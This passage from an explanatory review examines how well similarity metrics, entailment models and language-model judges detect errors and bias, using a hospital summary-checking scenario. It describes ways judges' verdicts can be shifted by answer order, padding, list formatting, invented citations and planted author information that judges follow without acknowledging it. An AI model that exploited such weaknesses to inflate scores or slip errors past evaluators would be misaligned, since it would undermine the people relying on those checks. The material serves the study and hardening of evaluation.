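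A metric can do well on a paired test like this even when no single threshold separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the right and wrong answers to one question score 0.9 and 0.8, and those to another score 0.7 and 0.6. The right answer scores higher both times, so detection is 100 percent. But a threshold that flags both wrong answers has to be above 0.8, so it also flags the right answer that scored 0.7.

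Pairing can't fully explain the gap, however, because the cosine still had an AUC of 0.94 when Marín pooled 10,000 HaluEval answers without pairing them. With an AUC that high, the false-alarm rate would normally be far below 100 percent, even at a strict threshold. The other main difference is that Marín compared answers with the question, while Sinha compared them with the source documents. A false answer built from names in the source can be very close to the source and still look unlike a normal answer to the question. This seems to me the more likely reason for most of the gap, but neither study tested it.

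HaluEval may also be unusually easy for this kind of test. ChatGPT wrote the dataset's false answers on request, and Marín suspects that the request left a recognizable trace in the text. He therefore asked a non-expert to answer 212 questions from memory, in fields such as medicine, finance and programming, and matched the length of the correct answers to that person's. Detection fell to between 69 and 78 percent. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote false answers to the same questions, detection was between 73 and 76 percent. Claude also wrote its answers on request, so the request alone cannot explain why HaluEval is easier.

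Errors were easier to detect when they brought in vocabulary from a different topic. For example, when asked how the gene-editing method CRISPR works, the writer described the correction of protein folding, which belongs to a different part of biology. Detection was 88 percent in subjects where wrong answers tended to do this. It was 57 percent in subjects where answers follow a fixed pattern, such as explanations of programming commands, because a wrong answer can follow the same pattern.

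Marín expects similarity to fail completely when the wrong answer is of exactly the right type, such as "Sydney" for the capital of Australia. He tested this on TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions, each with a true answer and a popular misconception. Cosine similarity to the question had an AUC of 0.365, where chance is 0.5, so the misconception was usually closer to the question. The true answers were longer and more cautious, which may partly explain this. The human-written answers all came from one person, and the embedding models were fairly small, so the figures could change with other writers and models.

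The hospital's situation is closer to Sinha's test than to Marín's. The hospital has one summary per patient, with no correct version to compare it against, and it needs a single threshold that works for all 1,000 summaries.

### Entailment models

The usual alternative to a similarity score is an entailment model, which takes two texts and estimates whether the first supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. Developers train it on pairs labelled with these three relations, so it can learn that "withhold" and "administer" make two otherwise identical instructions incompatible. To check a summary of a patient's notes, an evaluator supplies the notes as the first text and a sentence from the summary as the second.

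*TRUE* (2022) provided early evidence for entailment models by comparing 12 metrics on 11 datasets in which people had marked whether each text was consistent with its source. The best entailment model had an average AUC of 0.815, compared with 0.714 for BERTScore. A question-based method that generates questions from the output and checks whether the source gives the same answers reached 0.807. Averaging the scores of two entailment methods and the question-based one raised the AUC to 0.860.

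These methods did worse when the source was longer than about 200 words, which is a concern for a hospital with long patient records. They also missed subtle errors. In one example, the source text described "philately" as the English version of a French word, but the output called it a French word, and all three of the best methods accepted the error.

Later results are less encouraging. In Sinha's test, a single entailment model wrongly flagged 100 percent of good answers. A combination of two entailment models caught 93 percent of hallucinations but still wrongly flagged 57 percent of good answers. Frias found an AUC of 0.83 on one set of instructions and 0.53 on another set written separately, so success on one set may not carry over to another.

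In Marín's study, an entailment model picked the right answer over the human-written false one only 57.5 percent of the time, and on TruthfulQA its AUC was 0.311, even lower than that of cosine similarity. But he gave the model only the question and the answer. A question rarely contains the facts needed to support or contradict an answer, so we can't infer much from these results about how well entailment models check a summary against its notes.

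### What similarity can still detect

Similarity scores work well for detecting output that is about something else. Sinha's check separated the swapped answers perfectly, and in tests by Anschütz and colleagues, unrelated translations caused by far the largest drop in scores. In *TRUE*, BERTScore beat the entailment models on one dataset of chatbot replies, with an AUC of 0.879 against 0.826 for the best of them. Unsupported replies in that dataset shared far fewer words with their sources than supported ones did, so even a simple count of shared words did well.

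BERTScore can also help find missing content if enough is missing. Zhang and colleagues compared it with human ratings of how well shortened texts kept the meaning of the originals. BERTScore's recall, which falls when the output leaves out something in the reference, had a correlation of 0.64 with those ratings, compared with 0.46 for BLEU. But small omissions barely lower the score. When a translation left "running" out of "His car was still running in the driveway", people ranked it 299th of the 560 translations and BERTScore ranked it 49th.

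The hospital could therefore use low similarity scores to find summaries that are blank, cut off or filed under the wrong patient. The scores may miss a misfiled summary if both patients have the same illness, because their summaries may be too similar. The hospital should not treat a high score as approval of a summary.

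## How does a language model arrive at a quality score, and what moves it besides quality?

A language-model judge writes a score the same way it writes any other text. It computes a probability for each possible next word piece, then picks one. Anything in the prompt that changes those probabilities can change the score, even if it has nothing to do with quality.

### From prompt to number

*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) describes how a language model scores a news summary. The prompt states the task and defines one criterion, such as coherence on a scale from 1 to 5. The model then writes evaluation steps, for example to identify the article's main points and check that the summary presents them in a logical order. The evaluator adds those steps to the prompt, followed by the article, the summary and a form that ends with "Coherence:", where the model fills in the score.

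Liu and colleagues noticed that one number, often 3, tends to dominate, and that models rarely give decimals even when asked to. Many summaries therefore tie. Their solution uses the probability p(s) that the model assigns to each possible score s:

score = Σ p(s) × s

Suppose a judge gives one summary a probability of 0.1 for a score of 2, 0.6 for 3 and 0.3 for 4. The weighted score is 0.2 + 1.8 + 1.2 = 3.2. Another summary, with probabilities of 0.3 for 2, 0.6 for 3 and 0.1 for 4, gets 2.8. Taking only the most likely score would give both a 3. GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so Liu and colleagues estimated them by running the prompt 20 times with randomness switched on and counting how often each score came up.

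On the SummEval summaries, G-Eval with GPT-4 had an average rank correlation of 0.514 with human ratings, compared with 0.225 for BERTScore. For coherence, the full method had a correlation of 0.582. This fell to 0.564 without the evaluation steps, 0.560 without the probabilities and 0.513 without the description in the prompt, so the description contributed the most of the three.

A judge can also reason before it gives a verdict. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer to a maths question in 14 of 20 trials. That fell to 6 when GPT-4 had to solve the problem first, and to 3 when it solved the problem without seeing the answers and then received its own solution as a reference.

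When a judge writes out its reasoning, a program has to find the verdict in the text, and it sometimes can't. In one experiment in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, the program recorded a win for the first answer whenever it could not find a first-round verdict. A rule like this can make a judge look biased towards the first position.

### What 85 percent agreement showed

MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in the same paper, has 80 two-part questions on subjects from creative writing to maths. Six models answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, voted on which of two answers was better. GPT-4 agreed with the human votes 85 percent of the time, while people agreed with each other 81 percent of the time. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a strong judge can approximate human preferences about as well as another person can.

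Those percentages exclude ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers swapped places, which together made up over a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people. With these cases included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66 percent of the time, and people agreed with each other 63 percent of the time. Guessing would give about 33 percent, because there are now three possible outcomes.

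Many of the comparisons were also easy, because the six models ranged from LLaMA-13B, which had no training as an assistant, to GPT-4 itself. Agreement was nearly 100 percent when one model was far better than the other, but only about 70 percent when the two were similar in quality. An evaluator choosing between two good systems can expect agreement closer to 70 percent.

Norman and colleagues repeated the comparison with 21 newer judges and also calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

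κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Judges with about 85 percent agreement on MT-Bench had a kappa of only about 0.48. Most of this gap probably comes from leaving ties out of the agreement figure but not out of the kappa, although the paper attributes it to chance agreement. With a chance level of one third, 85 percent agreement gives a kappa of 0.78. A kappa of 0.48 corresponds to 65 percent agreement, which is almost exactly what Zheng and colleagues found with ties included.

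Agreement with people also doesn't show that a judge recognizes quality. Chen and colleagues found that a predictor using only the surface form of the two answers could reproduce 67.4 percent of MT-Bench's human votes. Much of a judge's agreement with people could therefore come from favoring the same presentation. When voters who disagreed with GPT-4 saw its explanation, they called it reasonable in 75 percent of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34 percent. The explanation may have included something they had missed, or it may only have been persuasive.

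### Order of presentation

To test for order effects, an evaluator shows the judge answer A followed by answer B, then B followed by A. The judge should pick the same answer both times. Zheng and colleagues ran this test on pairs of answers that GPT-3.5 had written to the same question. GPT-4 was consistent in 65 percent of cases and favoured whichever answer came first in another 30 percent. Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, was consistent in only 24 percent. The test was hard because some of the paired answers were nearly indistinguishable.

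Part of Claude-v1's inconsistency came from the label "Assistant A". When the researchers renamed the two assistants, its consistency rose to 56 percent. They suspected that the remaining order effect came from the training data or from the models' left-to-right processing of text, but they did not test either idea. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inside the Unfair Judge* that most research on judge bias changes the input and measures the score, which can reveal an effect without explaining it.

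Newer judges vary widely in how often a swap changes their verdict. Norman and colleagues measured this on MT-Bench and on the harder benchmark of objectively correct answers.

| Judge | Verdicts changed, MT-Bench | Verdicts changed, right-or-wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7% | 38.0% |
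| MiniMax M2.7 | 18.1% | 15.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 18.9% | 36.7% |

A judge may have almost no overall preference for either position and still often reverse its verdict when the order is swapped. MiniMax M2.7's share of verdicts for the first position was only 2 percentage points from an even split, because its reversals went in both directions and mostly cancelled out. Consistency also depends on the language of the text. In *BabelJudge* (2026), the small model Qwen2.5-7B gave the same verdict in both orders for only 48 percent of Swahili pairs.

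Zheng and colleagues handled reversals by declaring a winner only if the judge preferred the same answer in both orders, and calling everything else a tie. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of hospital summaries from two systems. It prefers system A in both orders 40 times, prefers system B in both orders 25 times, and reverses itself 35 times, so system A gets 40 wins, 25 losses and 35 ties. A reader who sees only the tally can't tell that the judge gave no usable answer on those 35 pairs. It never found the two summaries equally good, and one of them might contain a dangerous error.

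Dropping the ties afterwards can also make a weak judge look strong. Zheng and colleagues tested three judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. Without ties and reversals, GPT-4 agreed with the visitors 87 percent of the time, Claude 84 percent and GPT-3.5 83 percent. With them, the figures were 64, 53 and 54 percent. GPT-4 led mostly because it gave more firm verdicts, which the first set of figures does not reflect.

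It is better to report consistent wins, ties and reversals separately. Randomizing the order takes fewer judgments than testing both orders and balances out the bias over many comparisons, but any single verdict may still depend on the order.

### Length

Language-model judges may learn from people to favour long answers. Developers train many models on human preference votes, and a model can learn any bias in those votes.

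Zheng and colleagues tested judges for length bias with 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then placed the reworded list before the original, so that every point appeared twice. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the repetitive version 91 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for GPT-4. *When the Judge Changes*, which used a fixed piece of harmless padding, also reports less length bias in stronger judges, with a score of 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models.

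Norman and colleagues found that length had almost no effect on the verdict. For each of their 21 judges, the correlation between the verdict and the difference in the two answers' lengths was below 0.011, and for GPT-4o it was 0.003. But EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* describes tests in which changing an answer's length changed GPT-4o's verdict 36.6 percent of the time.

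Both results can be correct because they measure different things. The correlation shows whether longer answers win more often overall. If extra length helps in some comparisons and hurts in others, the correlation can be near zero even though length affects many verdicts. Fronset's *Judge Length Bias Flips Direction Between Similar Tasks*, which presents a company's own benchmark data, suggests how this could happen. The answers judges picked were shorter on average in 17 of 22 tasks and longer in the other 5. Those differences may partly reflect quality, but pooling all the tasks would hide them.

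Norman and colleagues also warn that they used one benchmark and one prompt, and that they turned off the judges' reasoning where they could. Their correlations are surprisingly small. With 2,391 comparisons, even a judge that ignored length would typically show a correlation of around 0.02 in either direction by chance. Combining the two presentation orders may have cancelled out part of the effect, but this is only a guess. For a hospital that wants to know whether padding could raise a summary's score, tests that add padding are better evidence than these correlations.

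The results may not carry over to other languages either. *BabelJudge* measured a susceptibility to length of 0.075 in English and 0.250 in Hindi.

Chen and colleagues suggest that results may also conflict because the labels used to check judges can themselves depend on length. RewardBench, a set of paired answers for testing judges, was designed to prevent this by making the preferred answers no longer than the rejected ones. As a result, the shorter answer is correct in 59.7 percent of pairs, which gives an advantage to a judge that favours short answers.

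A longer answer can also be the better one. A summary that lists every current medication is longer than one that leaves out two of them, and it should score higher for completeness, though it might reasonably score lower for succinctness. A judge has a length bias only if length changes its verdict by more than the content justifies.

Separating length from content is difficult even in a single sentence. When Chen and colleagues padded sentences with filler, some of the filler added new claims. After they used a program to block that kind of filler, the share of padded sentences that most readers thought had changed meaning fell to 11 percent. But the three readers still disagreed about added explanations of a term. One thought the explanation changed the claim in 32 of 46 sentences, while the other two almost never thought so. Chen and colleagues dropped both length edits from the study.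 A large effect in a length test may therefore include reasonable reactions to new content.

### Lists and formatting

Headings and lists make a text easier to read, which may be a good reason to prefer it if the criterion is clarity, but they aren't evidence that it is more accurate.

*Auditing the Judge*, a 2026 preprint from Microsoft and Yonsei University, searches cases where judges and people disagreed for features that could explain the disagreements. According to EconoTimes, this step used 1,830 "unanimous mismatches" between human assessments and model judgments. The paper then takes cases where judges and people agreed, rewrites answers to add one of those features, and counts how often the judge changes its verdict. Rewriting answers as comprehensive lists had the largest effect, changing an average of 28.6 percent of verdicts across judges and 39.4 percent for GPT-4o. The averages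 were 19.6 percent for a focus on implementation, 15.4 percent for a professional tone, 8.3 percent for technical jargon and 7.9 percent for a narrative structure.

Some of these rewrites could easily change the content as well as the presentation. Making a list comprehensive may add items, and focusing on implementation may add practical advice. People might also have changed their minds after reading the new versions. The 39.4 percent figure is good evidence that GPT-4o's preferences are easy to shift, but it does not isolate the effect of bullet points.

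Chen and colleagues found a much smaller effect. Reformatting a sentence changed 2.9 percent of verdicts on whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. They used only 20 format edits, but human readers had confirmed that none of them altered the claim. Their judges also answered a narrow question about one sentence, whereas presentation can influence a judge much more when it is choosing the better of two full answers.

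Testing a judge on questions with known correct answers avoids arguments about taste. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) describes a set of 500 maths examples in which the wrong answers have step headings and neatly typeset equations, while the correct answers are in plain text, so a judge that picks the polished answer has made a mistake. The judge would make some of these mistakes even without the formatting, so the evaluator also needs its error rate on the original answers.

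### Cited authority

Careful work often includes citations, so a model may learn to treat them as a sign of quality. But a judge that can't look up a source can't check whether it exists or supports the claim. An invented reference to a cardiology guideline could raise the score of a summary that gives the wrong dose.

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* tests authority much as it tests formatting, by making wrong answers look more authoritative and weakening correct ones. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) includes authority among 12 biases and reports that even strong judges, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were highly susceptible to several of them. The size of the effect probably depends on how convincing the invented source is. The judge's explanation may not reveal the problem, since Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges followed planted information about an answer's author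 without acknowledging it.

There is no complete list of the biases that affect a language model's quality scores. *BiasScope* (2026) uses a language model to search for new ones automatically, because tests based on known biases can find only what researchers already suspect.

### Prompt wording and random variation

The prompt can change a verdict. When Zheng and colleagues added three examples of good judgments, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both answer orders 77.5 percent of the time, up from 65 percent. They warned that greater consistency might not mean greater accuracy and that the examples could introduce new biases. The longer prompt also cost four times as much.

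An evaluator can tell the judge to ignore length or citations, but Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Models*, call this kind of correction brittle because instructions that help with one bias may not help with another. In the limited checks in *When the Judge Changes*, stronger judges seemed less sensitive to how the instructions were worded. An evaluator can test a judge's sensitivity by rewording the instructions without changing their meaning and scoring the same texts again.

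Random variation comes from how the model picks its words. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks something other than the most likely word piece. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95 percent of the time at a temperature of 0, but as little as 70 percent at 1. In their own tests, verdicts still varied somewhat at 0, and they varied more on the harder benchmark.

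This affects the order test too, because some reversals would have happened without a swap. The evaluator can estimate how many by repeating the same order several times.

### Replacing the judge

Developers regularly update and withdraw their models, so a long-running evaluation will eventually need a new judge. *When the Judge Changes* keeps the answers the same and changes only the judge. It compares four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model.

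Larger and newer judges were not always better. On LLMBar, a set of answer pairs designed to mislead judges, the smallest Qwen3 was right 46 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing, and the next size up was right 62 percent of the time. That increase in size also improved accuracy on votes from Chatbot Arena, but no other single step in either series brought a statistically reliable gain. On PandaLM, a broader set of human comparisons, the largest Qwen3 was right 77 percent of the time and the smallest 78 percent.

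The best judge also depended on the task. GLM-5.1 did best on LLMBar, MiniMax M2.7 on PandaLM, and mimo-v2-pro on the Chatbot Arena votes. More accurate judges were generally less affected by the order of the answers, but MiniMax M2.7 still changed 14.7 percent of its LLMBar verdicts when the order was swapped.

A judge model's character, as well as its capability, can change between versions. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, studied models with different trained characters and found that a judge's character shifted its scores on identical stories. A new version could therefore be stricter or more lenient without being better at recognizing quality.

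If the hospital's average accuracy score rises from 4.1 to 4.3 in the month it changes judges, the summaries may not have improved. To find out, the hospital can have both judges score the same older summaries. If the new judge's average is higher than the old judge's, at least part of the rise comes from the change of judge. Human grades for some of those summaries would help show which judge is more accurate.

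## Can a language-model judge catch factual errors?

A judge can check facts in three ways, depending on what it receives. It can compare a text with its source, such as a summary with the patient's notes. It can compare the text with a reference answer, such as a physician's summary of the same patient. If it receives neither, it must rely on what it learned in training. People call all three "LLM-as-a-judge", but their error rates are so different that a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

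### Checking from the judge's own knowledge

A judge without a source can detect when a text contradicts itself or common knowledge, but not when it contradicts a document the judge hasn't been given. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and answered that they didn't allow an estimate, although one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge given only this careful-sounding answer found nothing wrong in three attempts, but the same judge flagged the error when it was given the passages.

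A more capable judge still checks facts poorly without the source documents. Kumar and colleagues gave three judges 1,100 claims that people had already checked against documents. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty claims a judge flags and the share of sound claims it approves, so a judge that approves everything scores 50 percent. Without the documents, all three judges scored between 57 and 59 percent, although the most expensive, Claude Opus 4.8, cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the documents, they scored between 78 and 80 percent.

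A judge may well have learned the correct answer to a question about public facts, but it may also have learned the same mistake as the writer. If a model writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a judge trained on much the same web pages may confidently approve the error. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, call such failures silent because nothing in the verdict shows that the judge lacked the information it needed.

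Some of the results reported by Badshah and colleagues may reflect mistakes shared by the judge and the model that wrote the answers. They had small open models judge answers to factual questions without a reference, and calculated what share of the verdicts an evaluator could keep, starting with the most confident, if at most 20 percent of the kept verdicts could be wrong. On the two hardest sets of questions, the evaluator could keep 7 and 5 percent of Qwen3-8B's verdicts on its own answers, but 22 and 27 percent of its verdicts on answers by Llama 3.1 70B. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, the evaluator could keep 22 and 40 percent of the verdicts on the Qwen answers, but only 2 percent on each set for the Llama 3.1 70B answers. This evidence is only suggestive, because just two models wrote the answers. Badshah and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the Llama answers to their variety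 and to the knowledge needed to judge them.

A judge can also reject correct answers because they differ from the answer it would give. In one of Kumar and colleagues' tests, a judge flagged 20 percent of correct answers when it saw only the answer, and 54 percent when it also saw the question. They suggest that the question prompts the judge to generate its own answer, which it then treats as the reference. The two prompts also differed in wording, so the experiment can't confirm this. When the judge received the relevant facts as well, it flagged 15 percent.

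One remedy is to let the judge look things up. In Badshah and colleagues' system, the judge first gives a verdict from memory, and the program calculates the judge's uncertainty from the probabilities it assigned to "true" and "false". If the uncertainty is too high, the program searches the web for the question, adds the top three results to the prompt and asks again. If the judge is still too uncertain, it abstains and a person decides. The researchers used questions with known answers to set the uncertainty limits for searching and abstaining.

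Retrieval helped a great deal when the evaluator could tolerate a 20 percent error rate. On Natural Questions, the share of its own answers that Qwen3-8B could judge rose from 7 to 82 percent. With a 5 percent limit, no judge could decide more than 21 percent of cases on any dataset, and the judges could decide almost none on the two hardest. In 14 to 29 percent of cases, the search results made the judge less certain. These judges had at most 14 billion parameters, and larger ones would probably abstain less often. But even a larger judge couldn't use a web search to check what dose a particular patient takes.

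### Checking against the source

Kumar and colleagues measured how much the source helps a judge most thoroughly on RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked the errors in answers that language models wrote from supplied documents. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 400 answers containing 562 marked errors in total, and 100 answers with none. It judged each answer with and without the source. The prompts were otherwise the same, and both listed the kinds of error to look for. Each judgment combined three runs and included any error reported in at least one of them.

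The judge described errors in its own words, so the researchers needed a rule for deciding whether a description referred to a marked error. They tried two rules, which gave very different results.

| Matching rule | Errors found without the source | Errors found with the source |
|---|---|---|
| A small language model decides whether the complaint identifies the error | 65% | 91% |
| The complaint quotes text that overlaps with the error | 95% | 92% |

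The source helped the judge find 40 percent more errors under the first rule but made no clear difference under the second. A judge can satisfy the second rule, which Kumar and colleagues call "strict", by objecting to nearly everything, since it will then quote nearly every error. This judge did roughly that, making an average of 12.4 false complaints per error-free answer without the source and about 7.5 with it.

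RAGTruth's own scoring method avoids the matching problem by comparing the characters a judge flags with those people marked. By this method, the three judges flagged 73 to 80 percent of the text in error-free answers when they lacked the source, and 25 to 57 percent when they had it. Claude Opus 4.8 had an F1 of 0.217 without the source, while a cheaper judge had 0.336 with it. The source clearly helps a judge tell faulty text from sound text. It is less certain how many additional errors a judge finds with the source, because no person checked the matching decisions. A second language model did agree with at least 92 percent of them.

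Even 7.5 false complaints per error-free answer would overwhelm a hospital, though this number pools three runs and would be lower for one. In a further experiment, telling the judge exactly which requirements to check reduced false complaints by about 3.6 per answer. Numbering the source's sentences and requiring the judge to cite one for each complaint reduced them from 3.36 to 2.88, and the judge still found almost as many errors.

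The judge also needs the right source. When Kumar and colleagues gave it the source for a different answer, false complaints rose to 20.9 per error-free answer, well above the number with no source. A hospital that attaches the wrong patient's notes could therefore expect many false complaints about an accurate summary.

The judge needs only a small part of the source to check the claims in a text. When given only the three source sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11 percent of the source, the judge found 98 percent as many errors as with the full source, though it raised slightly more false alarms. This may help with long records, which judges can have trouble using. On one collection of long-document summaries, supplying the documents raised balanced accuracy only from 69 to 70 percent. But sentences chosen to match a summary's claims can't show that the summary left out something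 else, such as an allergy.

False complaints are especially harmful when a system automatically revises its text in response to them. Kumar and colleagues tested this with instructions whose requirements a program could check, such as a length limit. The first drafts met 84 percent of the requirements. After the writing model revised them using feedback from a judge that had not seen the instructions, they met 70 percent. When the model was told to revise but given no feedback, the revised drafts met 87 percent.

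### Checking against a reference answer

Judges do best when a question has a single correct answer and they can see it. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small models as judges of answers to maths, science and general questions. Each judge saw the correct answer and had to decide whether another model's answer was right. The best judge, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, was right 89.6 percent of the time overall and 92 to 98 percent of the time on the three sets of maths problems. A hospital could run a model of this size on its own computers.

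For judging short factual answers, a reference answer can be more useful than the source. On one collection of such answers, Kumar and colleagues' judge had a balanced accuracy of 92 percent when given the reference answer, 85 percent when given the relevant facts and 65 percent when given neither. Part of this advantage is trivial, because a correct short answer often repeats the reference.

For summaries, they found the opposite. The judge in this test checked about 630 sentences from news summaries, half of them with errors.

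| What the judge saw besides the summary | Faulty sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% |
| A reference summary | about 95% | 85% |
| The article | 84% | 31% |
| The article and a reference summary | 93% | 70% |

The judge treats a true detail as unsupported if the reference leaves it out, so the detail counts against the summary, as it does with similarity scores. Showing the judge the reference as well as the article more than doubled the false alarms, perhaps because two short texts are easier to compare than a summary and a full article. These results come from one judge and one collection, but two repeats gave nearly the same figures. The results suggest that a hospital should give its judge the patient's notes without a physician's summary.

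A judge may also fail to follow the reference it receives. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) cites 2026 work by Lee and colleagues in which judges of question answering failed when the reference conflicted with what they had learned in training. This could happen whenever a fact changes after the judge's training, for example when a new guideline lowers a recommended dose. An evaluator can test for it by changing some reference answers and checking whether the verdicts change to match.

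### Do judges lean towards approval?

Among the three best judges in Laddha and colleagues' study, 60 to 65 percent of the mistakes were false passes. The judges' lean toward approving answers is probably stronger than those percentages make it look, because wrong answers are usually in the minority. For example, if 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong and a judge makes 105 mistakes, of which 63 are false passes, it has approved 32 percent of the wrong answers and rejected 5 percent of the right ones.

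Some of those false passes may have been correct, however. A program determined the reference verdicts, and it marked a response wrong if it could not find a final answer in the text. If such a response was in fact right, a judge that passed it would have been marked as mistaken.

Sinha's comparison judge also leaned towards approval, missing a third of the hallucinations while flagging few faithful answers. Kumar and colleagues' judge flagged far too much. The instructions probably explain the difference, since asking a judge to list errors encourages it to find some, while asking for a single verdict on a plausible solution makes it easy to agree. In Laddha and colleagues' tests, an instruction to be lenient lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 10 percentage points, because it accepted wrong answers with plausible reasoning. An instruction to be strict lowered Phi-4-mini's accuracy by 12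 points when it reasoned at length, because it began rejecting correct answers. The instructions had little effect on the larger Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B when they gave quick verdicts.

Reasoning before giving a verdict does not always make a judge more accurate. On one set of maths problems, Qwen2.5-3B was right 96 percent of the time when it answered immediately and 86 percent when it reasoned first. Its additional mistakes were mostly on solutions with partly correct steps and a wrong final answer, where it followed the writer's argument to the wrong conclusion. But on questions about what a pronoun refers to, reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71 to 95 percent.

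### Checking claim by claim

Many evaluators ask the judge to split a text into separate claims and check each one, rather than judge the whole text at once. This can make the judge miss what the text leaves out. If a summary correctly lists three of a patient's five medications, every claim in it passes even though two medications are missing.

Zhang compared ways of splitting the task, using questions whose correct answers had several parts. Half of the answers given to the judge copied the reference in full, and the rest contained only about half of its content. The judge had to identify the incomplete answers, so a judge that approved everything would score 50 percent.

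| What the judge splits into claims | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | 77.8% | 56.5% | 55.0% |
| Nothing; it judges the whole answer | 85.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% |
| The reference | 97.5% | 93.3% | 86.8% |
| Both | 90.0% | 80.3% | 75.5% |

When GPT-4.1 split the answer into claims, it recognized only 16 percent of the incomplete answers. When it split the reference into claims and looked for each one in the answer, it recognized 87 percent. The test favours the second method because the incomplete answers were made by removing parts of the reference. The instructions for judging the whole answer also mentioned completeness, while those for splitting it did not.

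The ranking changed when the wrong answers were common misconceptions. Splitting the answer then gave 96 to 98 percent accuracy, versus 93 to 97 percent for judging it whole. Zhang also personally labelled 60 answers to the multi-part questions, using a less demanding standard of completeness, and splitting the answer did slightly better on those too. The best method depends on which errors matter. To find invented facts, the hospital's judge should list the claims in the summary and look for each one in the notes. To find omissions, it should list the important facts in the notes and look for each one in the summary. Splitting both the answer and the reference in one request worked less well than splitting the reference alone, so two separate requests may be better, though Zhang did not test this.

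Claim-by-claim checking doesn't always need a large language model. Kumar and colleagues built a checker that uses a small entailment model to compare each claim with the source. On RAGTruth it found 93 percent of the errors, about as many as the judge that was given the source, with a quarter fewer false positives. But when summaries paraphrased their sources heavily, it wrongly flagged 92 percent of the correct ones.

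### Claims that become too strong

A judge with all the evidence can still miss a small edit that makes a claim too strong. Chen and colleagues tested this with seven judges in four subject areas and found the average sensitivity of 0.319 mentioned earlier. Three people read each edited claim, and the researchers kept 246 edits that most readers said made the claim too strong and 96 that most said were harmless. They turned each judge's graded score into a verdict using a cut-off, chosen so that at least 90 percent of the harmless edits left the verdict unchanged.

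The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, detected 56 percent of the harmful edits, and Llama 4 Scout detected 9 percent. With a looser cut-off, the judges would detect more harmful edits but also flag more harmless ones.

The judges noticed 38.3 percent of edits that made a claim cover more cases, such as changing "this basin" to "all basins", but 26.2 percent of edits that made a claim more certain, such as changing "may improve" to "improves". All seven judges showed this difference, though it was tiny for Llama 4 Scout. However, they noticed one type of certainty edit, removing a condition, more often than some of the edits that widened a claim. They noticed the removal of a hedge least often, at 21 percent, so a hospital has particular reason to worry about a summary that turns "possible pneumonia" into "pneumonia". All seven judges were small or inexpensive models, and a stronger one might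 do better.

Chen and colleagues suggest that such weaknesses have gone unnoticed partly because the test sets used to validate judges are too easy to solve without reading for meaning. Surface-only predictors like the one described earlier for MT-Bench were right 55 to 67 percent of the time on four public test sets, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The lowest figure was for RM-Bench, which includes each answer in several styles, and the highest was for MT-Bench's human votes. To judge how meaningful a judge's agreement with such labels is, an evaluator can run a surface-only program on the same test set and compare its score with the judge's.

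### A correct judge with the wrong question

Asking a language-model judge a badly chosen question can seriously mislead researchers. In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, described in the first section, three language models planned a trip together, and one of them had instructions naming the wrong destination. When the models could read each other's messages, the judge counted their reports of this teammate's error as hallucinations, and the hallucination score rose from 0.289 to 0.554. In an earlier version of the study, the researchers had concluded from a similar rise that the error had spread through the team.

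The new version withdraws the earlier claim that wrong facts increased. Three judges from different companies rechecked the saved messages and recorded whether each one stated a wrong fact as its own claim or attributed it to someone else. The models' own false claims showed no clear increase. Of the 50 messages by teammates who could have picked up the wrong destination, 49 reported it as someone else's claim and one gave the correct destination. Most of the rise reported earlier came from teammates pointing out the error.

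The new labels also come from language models, and people have not yet checked them. In a second set of trips, planned by Llama models, 2 of 40 such messages did adopt the wrong destination, so errors may sometimes spread.

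## When a judge prefers its own model's text, is it biased or is the text better?

A judge that prefers its own model's text may be right, because strong models usually write better answers than weak ones. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), Chen, Wei and colleagues had Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B judge its own solutions against those of other models on 500 maths problems. It picked its own solution 86 percent of the time against Mistral 7B, but only 16 percent of the time against GPT-4o. The judge and the problems were the same in both cases, so how often a judge picks its own model's text depends heavily on the rival and can't show bias by itself.

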